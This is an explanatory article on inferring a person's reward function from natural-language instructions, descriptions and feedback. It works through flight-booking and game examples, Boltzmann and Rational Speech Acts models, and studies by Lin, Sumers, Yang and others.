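# Inferring what a user wants from instructions and feedback in natural language

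## What does it mean to infer a reward function from what someone says?

Inferring a reward function from language means estimating what a person values from what they say, well enough to act for them in situations they have not spoken about. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a flight-booking assistant. A user looks at a list of flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The assistant has to book that flight, but it also has to learn something about the user's preferences, because next month the list will be different and the user may not be there to choose. The user may like JetBlue in general, or the departure time may have suited them, or they may have been willing to pay more than usual this once.

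Booking the flight a user requests is instruction following, which means mapping a request to the right action in the present situation. Knowing what to book next month without a new request takes reward inference. Instruction following has been studied for longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) described an effective instruction follower as one that carries out the actions or reaches the goal its instruction specifies, and that copes with unfamiliar instructions at test time. In that setting, the agent always has an instruction. Some of the surveyed work derived a reward from the instruction's words, but that reward typically scores whether the agent has completed the task at hand ("Go to the red hat") and gives little guidance about what to do afterward.

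### Reward functions as weighted sums

A reward function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person values more. Its most common form is a weighted sum:

r(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₖφₖ(x)

Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of the outcome such as price or number of stops. Each θ is a reward weight, which sets how much that feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form to learn from expert demonstrations in tasks such as driving, where the trade-offs between aims are hard to specify. Lin and colleagues used eight features per flight. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, note that the training of large language models on human choices still typically assumes a linear function, but over what may be thousands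 of features that a neural network computes.

This example uses two features. The first is 1 if the carrier is JetBlue and 0 otherwise, and the second is the price in hundreds of dollars. The user's true weights are 2 and −1, so flying JetBlue is worth 200 dollars to them. The table gives the rewards for this "loyal" user and two other possible users, a "lavish" one who likes expensive tickets whatever the carrier and a "thrifty" one who cares only about paying less.

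| Flight | JetBlue? | Price | Loyal (2, −1) | Lavish (0, 1) | Thrifty (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| American | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Delta | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

The loyal user asks for the JetBlue flight because its reward of −1 is higher than the alternatives' −2 and −2.5. A lavish user would have asked for the same flight, so an assistant that mistakes one user for the other still books the right flight this time.

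Next month JetBlue costs 450 dollars, American 350 and Delta 200. The loyal user's rewards are now −2.5, −3.5 and −2, so they would want Delta. The assistant that inferred the user was lavish books JetBlue, and so does one that only learned the rule "book JetBlue". Both have followed all their instructions, but each has spent 250 dollars more than the user would have wanted.

This ambiguity extends beyond the example. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour, and the ambiguity increases with more features. When a student picks Brown University over Penn State, people assume that class sizes or the liberal arts influenced the choice. As Wojtowicz and colleagues observe, a standard preference model doesn't include that assumption and treats Brown's earlier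 place in the alphabet as an equally plausible reason.

### Updating on what the person chose

The usual way to handle several candidate reward functions is to keep all of them and adjust their probabilities as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ) · P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of each candidate beforehand, and the left-hand side is the posterior. The difficult term is P(choice | θ), the chance that a person with weights θ would choose what this person chose. If people always took the best option it would be 1 or 0 (leaving ties aside), and a single slip of the finger could rule out the truth for good. Models in psychology, economics and AI commonly use something more forgiving, the Boltzmann formula, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put at the centre of their account. In its simplest form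 it reads:

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen, and β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the person picks at random and the choice carries no information. As β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably, until each choice amounts to a hard constraint that no other option had a higher reward. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β.

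Suppose the loyal, lavish and thrifty profiles each start with a probability of one third, and β is 1. The chance of asking for the 300-dollar JetBlue flight is then 0.63 for a loyal user, 0.51 for a lavish one and 0.19 for a thrifty one. After the request, the posterior probabilities are 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14. Raising β to 5 reduces the thrifty profile's probability to almost zero but leaves loyal and lavish at 0.52 and 0.48, since both rank the same flight first. Only a different set of flights can distinguish them. If the user asks for the Delta flight next month, the probabilities (with β back at 1) become roughly 0.67 for loyal, 0.06 for lavish and 0.28 for thrifty. Averaging the weights under this posterior gives JetBlue a value of about 150 dollars, compared with the true value of 200.

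Lin and colleagues score such estimates by held-out accuracy. They generate 1,000 random sets of three flights and count how often the estimated and true weights give the same best flight. Guessing would get a third of them right. The measure ignores errors that never change a decision. For example, weights of 4 and −2 give the same best flight as 2 and −1 in every possible set. It also requires someone to know the true weights, which is why the researchers assigned preferences to their participants instead of asking about real ones. High held-out accuracy in such a game is therefore evidence that the inference method works, but weaker evidence that it would work for preferences people haven't first seen written as numbers.

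### Reading any signal as a choice

Inferring a reward function from what someone does is an older idea than inferring it from what they say. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat this as one case of a wider framework they call reward-rational choice. They argue that almost any human signal can be read as a roughly rational choice from a set of alternatives, provided one specifies what the alternatives were and which robot behaviour each corresponds to.

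For a demonstration, the alternatives are all the paths the person could have shown. For an off switch, the person can press it, which corresponds to the robot stopping where it is, or leave it alone, which corresponds to the robot carrying on as planned. Pressing the switch is a command to stop, but it also gives information about the reward function because it shows that the person prefers the robot stopping to carrying on. Praise and punishment also involve comparisons, since experiments show that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore read a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. With language, the alternatives are the other things the speaker might have said, and each sentence corresponds to the behaviours consistent with it.

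This scheme is attractive because signals of different kinds all yield a probability under the same formula. If the signals are independent given the reward function, the robot can multiply their probabilities, so that a demonstration and a later complaint both count toward one estimate. But somebody has to guess which alternatives the person was choosing between. Suppose the Delta flight sat below the edge of the user's screen. Their request for JetBlue then reveals nothing about whether they would pay 100 dollars more to avoid Delta, yet the formula will still treat it as evidence that they would. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and a larger one, that a wrong model of the human may produce a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Skalse and Abate have the same worry about inverse reinforcement learning, which needs a model of how behaviour relates to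 preferences even though the true relationship is very complex.

### Instructions, descriptions and evaluative feedback

People use language in several ways to change how a machine behaves. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) give the example of a household robot learning where to recharge. If its owner wants it in the living room and finds it there, they might say "Great job". This is evaluative feedback, which praises or criticizes something the system has already done. If the owner finds it in the kitchen, they might say "You should have gone to the living room", an instruction that names the right action, though too late for the robot to follow it. Or they might say "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", a description of what the speaker values.

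Each kind of utterance gives different information about the weights. "Good choice", said after the assistant has booked the 300-dollar JetBlue flight, gives credit to the whole booking, including both the carrier and the price. "Book the JetBlue flight" also refers to a complete bundle of features, and the listener has to work out which of them mattered. A description such as "I like JetBlue" is about the carrier's weight itself. A listener who takes it as literally true can rule out the lavish and thrifty profiles at once, because both give the carrier a weight of zero. Two rounds of requests, by contrast, left more than a quarter of the probability on the thrifty profile.

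Descriptions seldom specify how much of one feature a person would give up for another. "I like JetBlue" is true of someone who would pay 20 dollars extra to fly with it and of someone who would pay 200. Lin and colleagues found that even users who tried to describe as much of their reward function as possible left these trade-offs unclear. A request for a particular flight at a particular price does bound the trade-off, as long as the person is choosing carefully.

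Grammar is a poor guide to whether an utterance is an instruction or a statement of preference. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is phrased as a statement about the speaker's wishes but works as an instruction. Many of the sentences that Lin and colleagues collected do both. For example, "one stop that is short" picks out a flight on the screen and also suggests that the speaker prefers short layovers.

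### What the speaker could have said instead

Listeners routinely take more from a sentence than its words strictly mean. If Alex "ate some of the cookies", most people conclude that Alex left a few, although the sentence would also be true if Alex had eaten every one. They get there by asking why the speaker did not say "all". This is pragmatic inference, and the Rational Speech Acts framework, which Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, set out at length, turns it into three formulas. Here w is a possible state of the world and u an utterance:

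Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · log L₀(w | u))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if the utterance u is true in state w and 0 if it is false, so the literal listener just rules out the states where the utterance is false. The speaker favours utterances that would lead such a listener to the right state. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice of words. The rationality parameter is the same as in the Boltzmann formula, although linguists usually write it α. Many versions also subtract a penalty for long or difficult utterances.

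Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the example with four cookies, assuming at the start that Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from zero to four. On hearing "some", the literal listener assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of one, two, three and four cookies. If the speaker knows that Alex ate all four, "all" would make the literal listener certain of the right answer, while "some" would give that answer a probability of only 0.25. With the rationality parameter at 1, this speaker therefore says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. A speaker who knows that Alex ate one, two or three can only say "some". The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore assigns a probability of about 0.31 to each of one, two and three cookies and about 0.06 to four, and so concludes that "not all" is very likely but not certain. Prior beliefs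 can still override this inference. For example, if Alex is known for eating everything, four may remain the best guess even after "some".

An example in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) is closer to picking a flight off a list. A speaker uses one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects equally well, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so the model gives a 60% probability that the speaker meant the blue square and 40% that they meant the blue circle. In an experiment reported by Goodman and Frank, participants saw similar arrays of shapes and divided 100 dollars in bets among the possible answers. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets, which supports the framework as an account of how listeners reason in small,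 closed games. It is less clear that speakers behave as the formula assumes. Goodman and Frank note that helpful speakers often give more detail than necessary, and describe the speaker's rationality as an assumption, perhaps an optimistic one, that listeners make.

To infer a reward function, we let w stand for the speaker's reward weights instead of the number of cookies. Jeon and colleagues call their treatment of language equivalent to Rational Speech Acts. The two have the same structure, but the speaker's aim is different. In the cookie example, the speaker wants the listener to believe the right thing, whereas in reward-rational choice the speaker wants the robot to do something with a high reward. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it literally. But a speaker who wanted the robot to stay put would have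 said so, so a pragmatic robot can infer that it should go somewhere while avoiding the water.

The speaker's aim affects what the flight assistant can infer. In the first month, "the JetBlue flight" and "the most expensive flight" refer to the same ticket. If the speaker only wants that ticket booked, the two phrases work equally well, and the choice between them reveals nothing about the weights. The choice becomes informative if people also tend to name the things they care about, as Lin and colleagues assume in their model. Every such inference depends on an accurate model of the speaker. For the cookie example, *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) notes that if the listener's model of the speaker is wrong, the listener's inferences will be wrong too.

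### One person's preferences and the average judgment

"Reward" has another common use, in the training of language models, and the two are easy to confuse because the mathematics is nearly identical. Developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

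This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1, but it differs in whose reward is being inferred. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model trained on everyone's answers together estimates the average opinion, as if there were a single user whose preferences matched the population mean.

Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's favourite disappoints the 49% every time, and one that alternates in proportion disappoints everybody about half the time. If each person's preference is firm, no policy that ignores who is asking can please more than 51% of them on average, while a system that knows the individual could please them all. More data from the same population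 will not remove this limit, because a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences is already estimating what it was designed to estimate. Where users agree, the limit disappears, and Barreto and colleagues' analysis favours the pooled model, which may need fewer training examples.

Barreto and colleagues address this problem by returning to a weighted sum. They learn a set of general features from many people's comparisons, freeze them, and fit only the weights for each new user. Those weights are one person's θ, like the one the flight assistant tries to infer, but they are fitted to a handful of choices between responses rather than to anything the user has said. A pooled reward model can predict very well which answer most people will like and still have no estimate of θ for the person typing. A language model prompted to judge responses may also lack that estimate, unless the prompt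 specifies whose preferences to apply.

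## How is free-form feedback turned into reward weights?

Sumers and colleagues use sentiment analysis and linear regression to turn comments such as "Great job" into the weights of a linear reward function, which has one weight per feature. They treat how positive a comment is as a noisy measurement of the reward of whatever it describes, then look for the weights that best explain all the measurements so far.

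The researchers developed the method using a two-player online game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per level to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each, but could not see these values. The other player, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each level. An object's colour determined the sign of its value, and its shape determined the magnitude. With three colours and three shapes, a teacher's preferences can be represented by nine weights, one for each kind of object. The researchers shuffled the colours and shapes between pairs of players, so pink squares might be the best objects for one teacher and among the worst for another.

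### Scoring a comment and finding its subject

Sumers and colleagues first split each message at its punctuation marks and use VADER, a program built for social media posts, to give each piece a sentiment score from −1 to 1. They then multiply each score by 30.

The next step is to identify which features the comment is about. Praise and criticism are about the features of the objects the learner collected. An instruction such as "Top left would have been better" is about the features of the objects in the top left corner. A description is about the features it names, and a list of synonyms ("pink", "magenta", "violet") is enough to find them. A classifier trained on 685 labelled messages determines which of these three rules applies. The result is a list of numbers, f, with one entry per feature, scaled to add up to 1.

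| Comment | Form | Features it is about | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | Evaluative | Whatever the learner collected | +17 |
| "Not a good move" | Evaluative | Whatever the learner collected | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | Imperative (an instruction) | Objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Descriptive | Blue squares | +13 |
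| "I think Yellow is bad" | Descriptive | Yellow objects | −16 |

The last step is Bayesian linear regression. It assumes that the sentiment score s is the weighted sum of the features in question plus some random noise:

s = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₖwₖ + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.5. Before any feedback, each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. After a first comment, the best estimate of weight i is:

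wᵢ = 25 · fᵢ · s / (25 · Σfⱼ² + 0.5)

Suppose the first comment is the description of light-blue squares, with a score of 13. All of f is on one feature, so that feature's weight moves from 0 to 25 × 13 / 25.5, or about 12.7, and the others stay at 0. This single comment removes most of the uncertainty about the weight, reducing its variance from 25 to about 0.5, because sentiment is modeled as a very accurate measurement.

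Suppose the first comment is "Keep it up excellent", with a score of 17, and that 60% of what the learner collected was feature A and 40% was feature B. The squares of these shares (0.6 and 0.4) sum to 0.52, so the denominator is 13.5. A's weight moves to about 18.9 and B's to about 12.6. A gets more credit only because the learner collected more of it. The update would have been the same even if B had earned all the points and A had lost a few.

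The posterior reflects this uncertainty. The variances fall only to 8.3 and 17.6, and the two weights become strongly negatively correlated because the praise constrains their combined value but not how it is divided between them. If the teacher then describes A with a score of 13, the estimate for A drops to 13.3 and the estimate for B rises to 20.0, although the teacher has not mentioned B. A description can therefore correct how credit from earlier praise was divided.

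Some of these estimates are well above 10, the most that any object is worth. This does little harm in itself, since only the relative sizes of the weights affect the learner's choices. A bigger problem is that sentiment measures enthusiasm as well as value. A cheerful teacher may write "excellent" about a mediocre result, and how much people praise a result depends on what they expected. The regression has no term for either effect, so it would credit every object the learner picked up, including the ones that lose points.

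### Testing the method with live teachers

Sumers and colleagues first recorded how people teach each other, using 104 pairs who played ten levels each. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of these episodes, descriptions in 34% and instructions in only 6%, with some episodes containing more than one form. Teachers tended to describe at first and switch to praise as their learners improved. Instructions were probably rare because spelling out the best set of objects is harder than naming a good colour, though teachers in other settings may favour instructions over descriptions.

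The researchers then recruited 148 more people and paired each with one of three artificial learners. Scores were the percentage of the highest possible points, averaged over the ten levels. The "literal" learner described above scored 34.7, a "pragmatic" version scored 42.8, and a neural network scored 35.0. Human learners had scored 44.3, but the comparison favors them because they saw their running score after each level and the artificial learners did not.

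The pragmatic learner differs from the literal one in two ways. Teachers often wrote just "pink circles" or "top left", which VADER rates as neutral, so the pragmatic learner treats neutral comments as positive and scores them 15. After every update, it also makes a second one, with a score of −30, on all the features the comment left out, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters and anything they omit is probably not worth collecting. These rules are shortcuts that skip the step-by-step reasoning about speakers in the Rational Speech Acts formulas, but together they added an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9).

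The negative update suits a game in which the learner can reach only one corner and has to ignore most of what is on the screen. It would be risky elsewhere. If a flight customer says "I like JetBlue", the rule would lower the weights on Delta and on arriving early, even though the customer expressed no dislike of either.

The neural network does not use the classifier, the synonym list or VADER. It takes the words of the message and a count of the objects the learner collected, and predicts all nine weights directly. Sumers and colleagues trained it on 388 episodes, expanded by rewriting each one for all 36 possible assignments of colours and shapes. Without any labels for the forms of feedback, the network learned to map colour and shape words to weights and to spread praise over the objects collected. It misinterpreted descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training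 data. This failure is more serious than the average score suggests, because users make these comments to tell the system what to avoid.

The network did better when it received comments from many different teachers. In that setting, it scored 53.2 on descriptions alone, against 40.6 for the literal learner and 58.2 for the pragmatic one. With one live teacher at a time, it only tied with the literal learner, which suggests that individual teachers' habits of speech can hurt its performance.

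### Using a language model as the translator

The hand-built parts worked because the game was small. Every instruction referred to a corner, and people use a limited number of words for a color such as pink. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a large language model to interpret comments instead. The prompt contains the comment, the agent's path, and the names and positions of nearby landmarks. The model first classifies the comment as an evaluation or a correction of the path, then returns a list of states (here, squares on a grid), each labeled good or bad. These labels update a separate reward estimate for every square.

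This assigns credit more precisely than a single score for the whole path. For example, one participant wrote that steps 1 and 2 were correct and that the agent should go above the clock. The first part of the comment labels two squares the agent visited, and the second labels one it may never have tried, which praise cannot do. After a single comment, agents trained this way cut their error by 42%, more than agents that received the true reward for each square they visited.

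In the main experiment, 26 participants tried to guide an agent along a path that only they could see. Over four rounds, they either wrote comments or chose the better of two attempts. When participants first read short tips on phrasing their comments, 25.5% of the comment runs ended with exactly the right path, compared with none of the comparison runs. Without the tips, none of the comment runs succeeded, and their average error was not significantly different from that of the comparison runs (p = 0.55).

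Participants without the tips wrote things like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which doesn't help a system that has to infer where the path is. The tips were to avoid mentioning the path, earlier attempts or directions of movement, and to refer to step numbers and furniture instead. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also passed the same comments through other language models. The highest success rate was 31.4% with the tips and 8.8% without them. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in this test (GPT-4.5 was among the newest) and would probably make better use of vague comments. But the system would still need access to what the user is looking at, because even a stronger model can't locate a grey path that isn't in the prompt.

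The method also beat a "sentiment" condition modelled on Sumers and colleagues' work. Participants in that condition gave only an overall verdict, such as "it is horrible", which the system applied to every square on the path. The result is good evidence against relying on praise and criticism alone, but it doesn't test the full regression method, which also uses descriptions and instructions.

Labels for individual squares also don't carry over to another room. In a second test, with a simulated robot arm, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues trained a neural network on the labels so that the reward estimate would also cover positions nobody had commented on. Ten comments raised the arm's reward by 40%, while ten comparisons were too few to get it near the target. The researchers still had to write a new prompt by hand for each environment.

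Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, stay closer to the original regression. They keep a short list of features with one weight each, and combine what a person says with a physical correction. For example, a driver in a semi-autonomous car nudges the steering wheel and says "Stay away from the cones!" The nudge changes several features at once, including the distance to the cones and the position in the lane. A language model reads the remark along with these changes and returns three things: which features the driver is talking about, how much each weight should shift, and how confident it is in each shift. The update for each weight is then:

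new θᵢ = θᵢ + (v · Δᵢ + μᵢ) / (λ · v + 1)

Δᵢ is the change that the nudge made to feature i, and μᵢ is the shift that the language model suggests. The variance v is small when the model is confident. λ sets how strongly the weight is held at its current value, and is low for features the driver mentioned and high for the rest. With λ = 1 and a confident suggestion (v = 0.25), the weight moves by 0.2 times the nudge plus 0.8 times the suggestion. With a vague remark (v = 4), it moves by 0.8 times the nudge plus 0.2 times the suggestion. If the driver did not mention the feature and λ = 100, the nudge moves the weight by only about 0.01 times the nudge. Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic learner instead lowers a feature's weight when the feature goes unmentioned.

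Fifteen non-expert drivers used the system in a simulator with a real steering wheel. It learned weights closer to the target than a version that used physical corrections alone (p = 0.040) or one that used the language model's suggestions alone (p = 0.015). In earlier simulations, the language-only version had done almost as well as the full one. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulations and the driver study to the way real people talk. The simulated remarks corresponded directly to features, while real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which could reflect any of several preferences. Participants found the combined system more understandable than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use.

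### Remarks that compare

Much everyday feedback is relative. Someone who tells a robot "slower" is saying that this movement was too fast, not that slow movement is good in general. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such feedback that does not need a list of named features when it learns from a user.

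The first step is to train two neural networks to represent robot movements and sentences as vectors in the same space. The training data consists of pairs of movements, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. Training adjusts the networks so that the sentence's vector, ψ, points in the same direction as φ(B) − φ(A), the difference between the movements' vectors. This step doesn't involve preferences, so "Move faster" is the right label whenever B is faster, whether or not anyone would want that.

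When a user then watches a movement and says "slower", the system adds the direction for "slower" to the point for that movement. The sum stands for an imaginary, improved version. The system trains a reward model to prefer the improved version to the original, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It also trains the model to prefer this improvement to those that other remarks would have produced, on the grounds that the user could have commented on anything and chose speed. For a linear reward function with weights w, the two probabilities are:

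P(improved version preferred to the original) = σ(w · ψ)

P(this improvement preferred to another) = σ(w · ψ − w · ψ′)

Here ψ′ is the direction for some other remark, such as "move farther from the stove". The first formula expresses the literal content of the remark, and the second expresses a pragmatic inference from the choice of subject. In simulations, reward models trained with both did better than those trained with either alone. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for the reward instead of a linear function. For a word like "slower", a network can represent a preferred speed, whereas a linear reward would always rate slower movement as better.

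Their simulations also compare following remarks with learning from them. One version of the system only looked for a movement that differed from the last one in the way the user had asked. Its movements improved but never reached the best one, because it kept no memory of earlier remarks and could cycle between fairly good options. The reward model used the whole history of remarks and identified the best movement or came close.

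In a study by Yang and colleagues, ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 comparative remarks in one session and chose between 20 pairs of movements in another. Average survey scores were 23.9% higher for the language method. Answering also took 11.3% less time with language, even though participants had to type, because they watched one movement per question instead of two. Participants also gave higher ratings over the course of the session to movements selected using the reward model trained on language (p < 0.05). Comparisons did better on convenience, with eight of the ten participants satisfied, compared with six for language.

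A later version of the work, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds a way to choose which movement to show next. The system looks for a movement where it cannot predict the user's remark but could if it knew their preferences, such as one that is too fast under some plausible preferences and too slow under others. In a further study with ten people, survey scores rose by another 8.31% on average, though the improvement in the ratings of the robot's movements was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 movements to choose from, so 20 random questions already covered many of the same movements.

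The method depends heavily on its first stage. For the spoon task, the researchers needed 321 robot movements and about 500 sentences. They generated the sentences from a short list of hand-picked features, so the training data still reflects those features even though the reward model is never given them. The system cannot interpret remarks about objects missing from that data. Hirota and colleagues add that each remark in their data concerns a single feature, and that real users say vaguer things, such as "Be careful around that stove."

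### Asking for the reason

Comparisons remain popular because they are easy to answer, and researchers can ask for a little more information alongside them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which of two options they prefer, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered to the decision. The method then treats any feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice.

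If people mention every feature that affects their choice, the system can use their explanations to create new training data. Suppose a forager prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and does not mention its weight. The forager should still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped weights, so the system adds the swapped pair to its training set with the same answer. If only two of a flight's eight features mattered, swapping the other six between two flights in every possible combination would turn one answer into as many as 64.

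In simulations with six-feature mushrooms, the method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to learn an accurate reward function. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered and smallest when all six did. The method also did better than comparisons alone when Peng and colleagues tested it on flight descriptions that people had written for Lin and colleagues' study, using GPT-4 to pick out the relevant features. The same pattern appeared when 36 people answered questions about mushrooms, although the researchers had told them which mushrooms to prefer.

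The participants who gave reasons did not report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms. But a third group, who compared features without giving reasons, found the task more frustrating. This is odd, because the people who gave reasons also compared features. With only 12 people in each group, the study can't show that giving reasons takes no extra effort.

People also leave out things that matter to them. For example, flying JetBlue is worth 200 dollars to the "loyal" flight customer from earlier. Offered JetBlue at 200 dollars or Delta at 300, they choose JetBlue and truthfully explain that it is cheaper. The method infers that the carrier is irrelevant, swaps the carriers, and records that this customer would choose Delta at 200 dollars over JetBlue at 300. In fact, they would pay the extra 100 dollars for JetBlue, so the method has produced false evidence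 from an incomplete explanation.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasons people give for their preferences to make a reward model less reliant on coincidences in the training data. If every large box in that data is red and every small one is blue, a reward model can predict a preference for large boxes perfectly using only colour, but it will give the wrong box a higher reward once the colours change. The method needs no list of features. It converts a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space that represents the robot's movements, then splits each movement into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. One version trains the reward model so that the first part explains the person's choice while the second contributes equally to both options.

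In a simulated task of picking up the larger cube, with two tasks in training, a model trained on comparisons alone chose correctly 60% of the time after the colours were swapped. Adding reasons with the new method raised this to 82%, while an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method reached 62%. The gains were uneven, and on one of four tasks in a larger test the new method did slightly worse than comparisons alone. Hwang and colleagues also found that most of the benefit remained when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, so a system would not need to ask for one every time. However, a program generated the reasons from the true reward function, so they were all accurate, unlike the flight customer's incomplete one.

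A reason is also hard to use if it concerns something the system doesn't represent. If a traveller chooses JetBlue for the legroom but the list of features contains only carrier, price and timing, a linear model will attribute the preference to the carrier and favour JetBlue flights even when they have little legroom. One way to avoid a fixed list is to have a language model write a profile of the user from chat. Another is to let people add features to the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does this for robots, using spoken or written corrections both to specify features and to learn their weights.

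## What does an instruction reveal beyond the action it asks for?

When a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", an assistant can learn about their preferences from both the flight they ask for and their wording. Early methods for inferring rewards from instructions relied mainly on the requested action. Lin and colleagues built a model that also uses the wording, and measured how much each source contributes in a flight-booking game.

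### From words to actions to rewards

Robotics researchers began linking commands to reward functions because a fixed sequence of movements is of little use when the environment changes, such as when furniture is moved. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) trained a system on English commands and demonstrations of each one. The system learned to connect each command to a reward function, and the robot then worked out its own movements. The same command therefore worked in new environments and on another robot with a different set of actions.

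Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, give the mathematics of a simpler forerunner. Their agent moves around a grid of coloured rooms and can push toys between them. Each training example pairs a sentence S with a demonstration T, and the system estimates which reward function R lies behind both:

P(R | S, T) ∝ P(R) · P(T | R) · P(w₁ | R) · P(w₂ | R) · …

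P(T | R) is the Boltzmann formula applied to the demonstration, and each w is a word in the sentence. The algorithm alternates between matching examples to reward functions and re-estimating how likely each word is under each reward function. After training, it can interpret a sentence without a demonstration.

The researchers trained the model on six sentences, three about going to the green room and three about taking a star there. It interpreted "Go to green room" correctly, with odds of almost 500 to 1. But it took "Go with the star to green" as a request to go to the green room without the star, with odds of 25 to 1. It ignores word order and meaning, so it gave too much weight to the word "go".

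*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) replaced the word counts with a neural network that computes a reward from a command and a view of the surroundings. Training raises the estimated reward for places the demonstrator visits more often than an ideal agent would under the current estimate, and lowers it for places the demonstrator visits less often.

Fu and colleagues tested this in simulated houses with commands such as "go to the cup" and "move the pan to the living room". In houses outside the training data, the learned rewards led to success on 36.4% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a network trained to copy the right actions. The reward for "go to the fruit bowl" can be little more than a fruit bowl detector, which works in any house, whereas the copying network needs a new route for every floor plan. However, the 36.4% depends on a planner that knows the layout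 of the house. An agent that had to learn its way around by trial and error succeeded only 8% of the time. Zhou and Small later applied a related method to Room-2-Room, a set of navigation instructions for realistic buildings, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (2020).

These methods suit commands that describe a goal completely. "Go to the cup" tells the robot everything it needs for the errand, so it doesn't have to interpret why the user said "cup". The flight customer's request, however, is only partial evidence of what they will want next month. A system that goes from words to actions to rewards first maps "the JetBlue flight" to one of the flights on the screen, then infers what preferences would lead someone to choose it. If the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, a request for "the most expensive flight" maps to the same option, and the system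 draws the same conclusions about the user.

Lin and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that everything an utterance reveals about the reward comes through the action. This description is slightly inaccurate for the 2012 model, which connects words directly to reward functions. But those reward functions represent errands, such as taking the star to the green room, and not the lasting tastes that might lead one person to choose different things on different days.

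### A speaker with two aims

Lin and colleagues assume that people choose their words for two purposes. They want the right flight booked now, and they want the assistant to learn enough to book the right one later. The probability that a person with reward weights θ says u when looking at a set of flights M is a mixture of the two:

P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

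The researchers call α the speaker's "nearsightedness". It is unrelated to the rationality parameter that linguists also write as α. A speaker with α = 1 cares only about the present booking, while one with α = 0 describes their tastes without regard to what is on the screen. This is why M does not appear in the last term.

The action term has two steps. The speaker settles on a flight, written ξ, and then finds words for it:

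P_action(u | θ, M) = Σ P_refer(u | ξ, M) · P_opt(ξ | θ, M)

The sum runs over the flights on offer, and P_opt is the Boltzmann formula. Participants in the game mostly asked for their best flight, so Lin and colleagues set the rationality parameter β to infinity, which leaves only the best flight in the sum.

P_refer depends on a listener model, an instruction follower that estimates which flight an utterance refers to:

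P_refer(u | ξ, M) ∝ P_listener(ξ | u, M)

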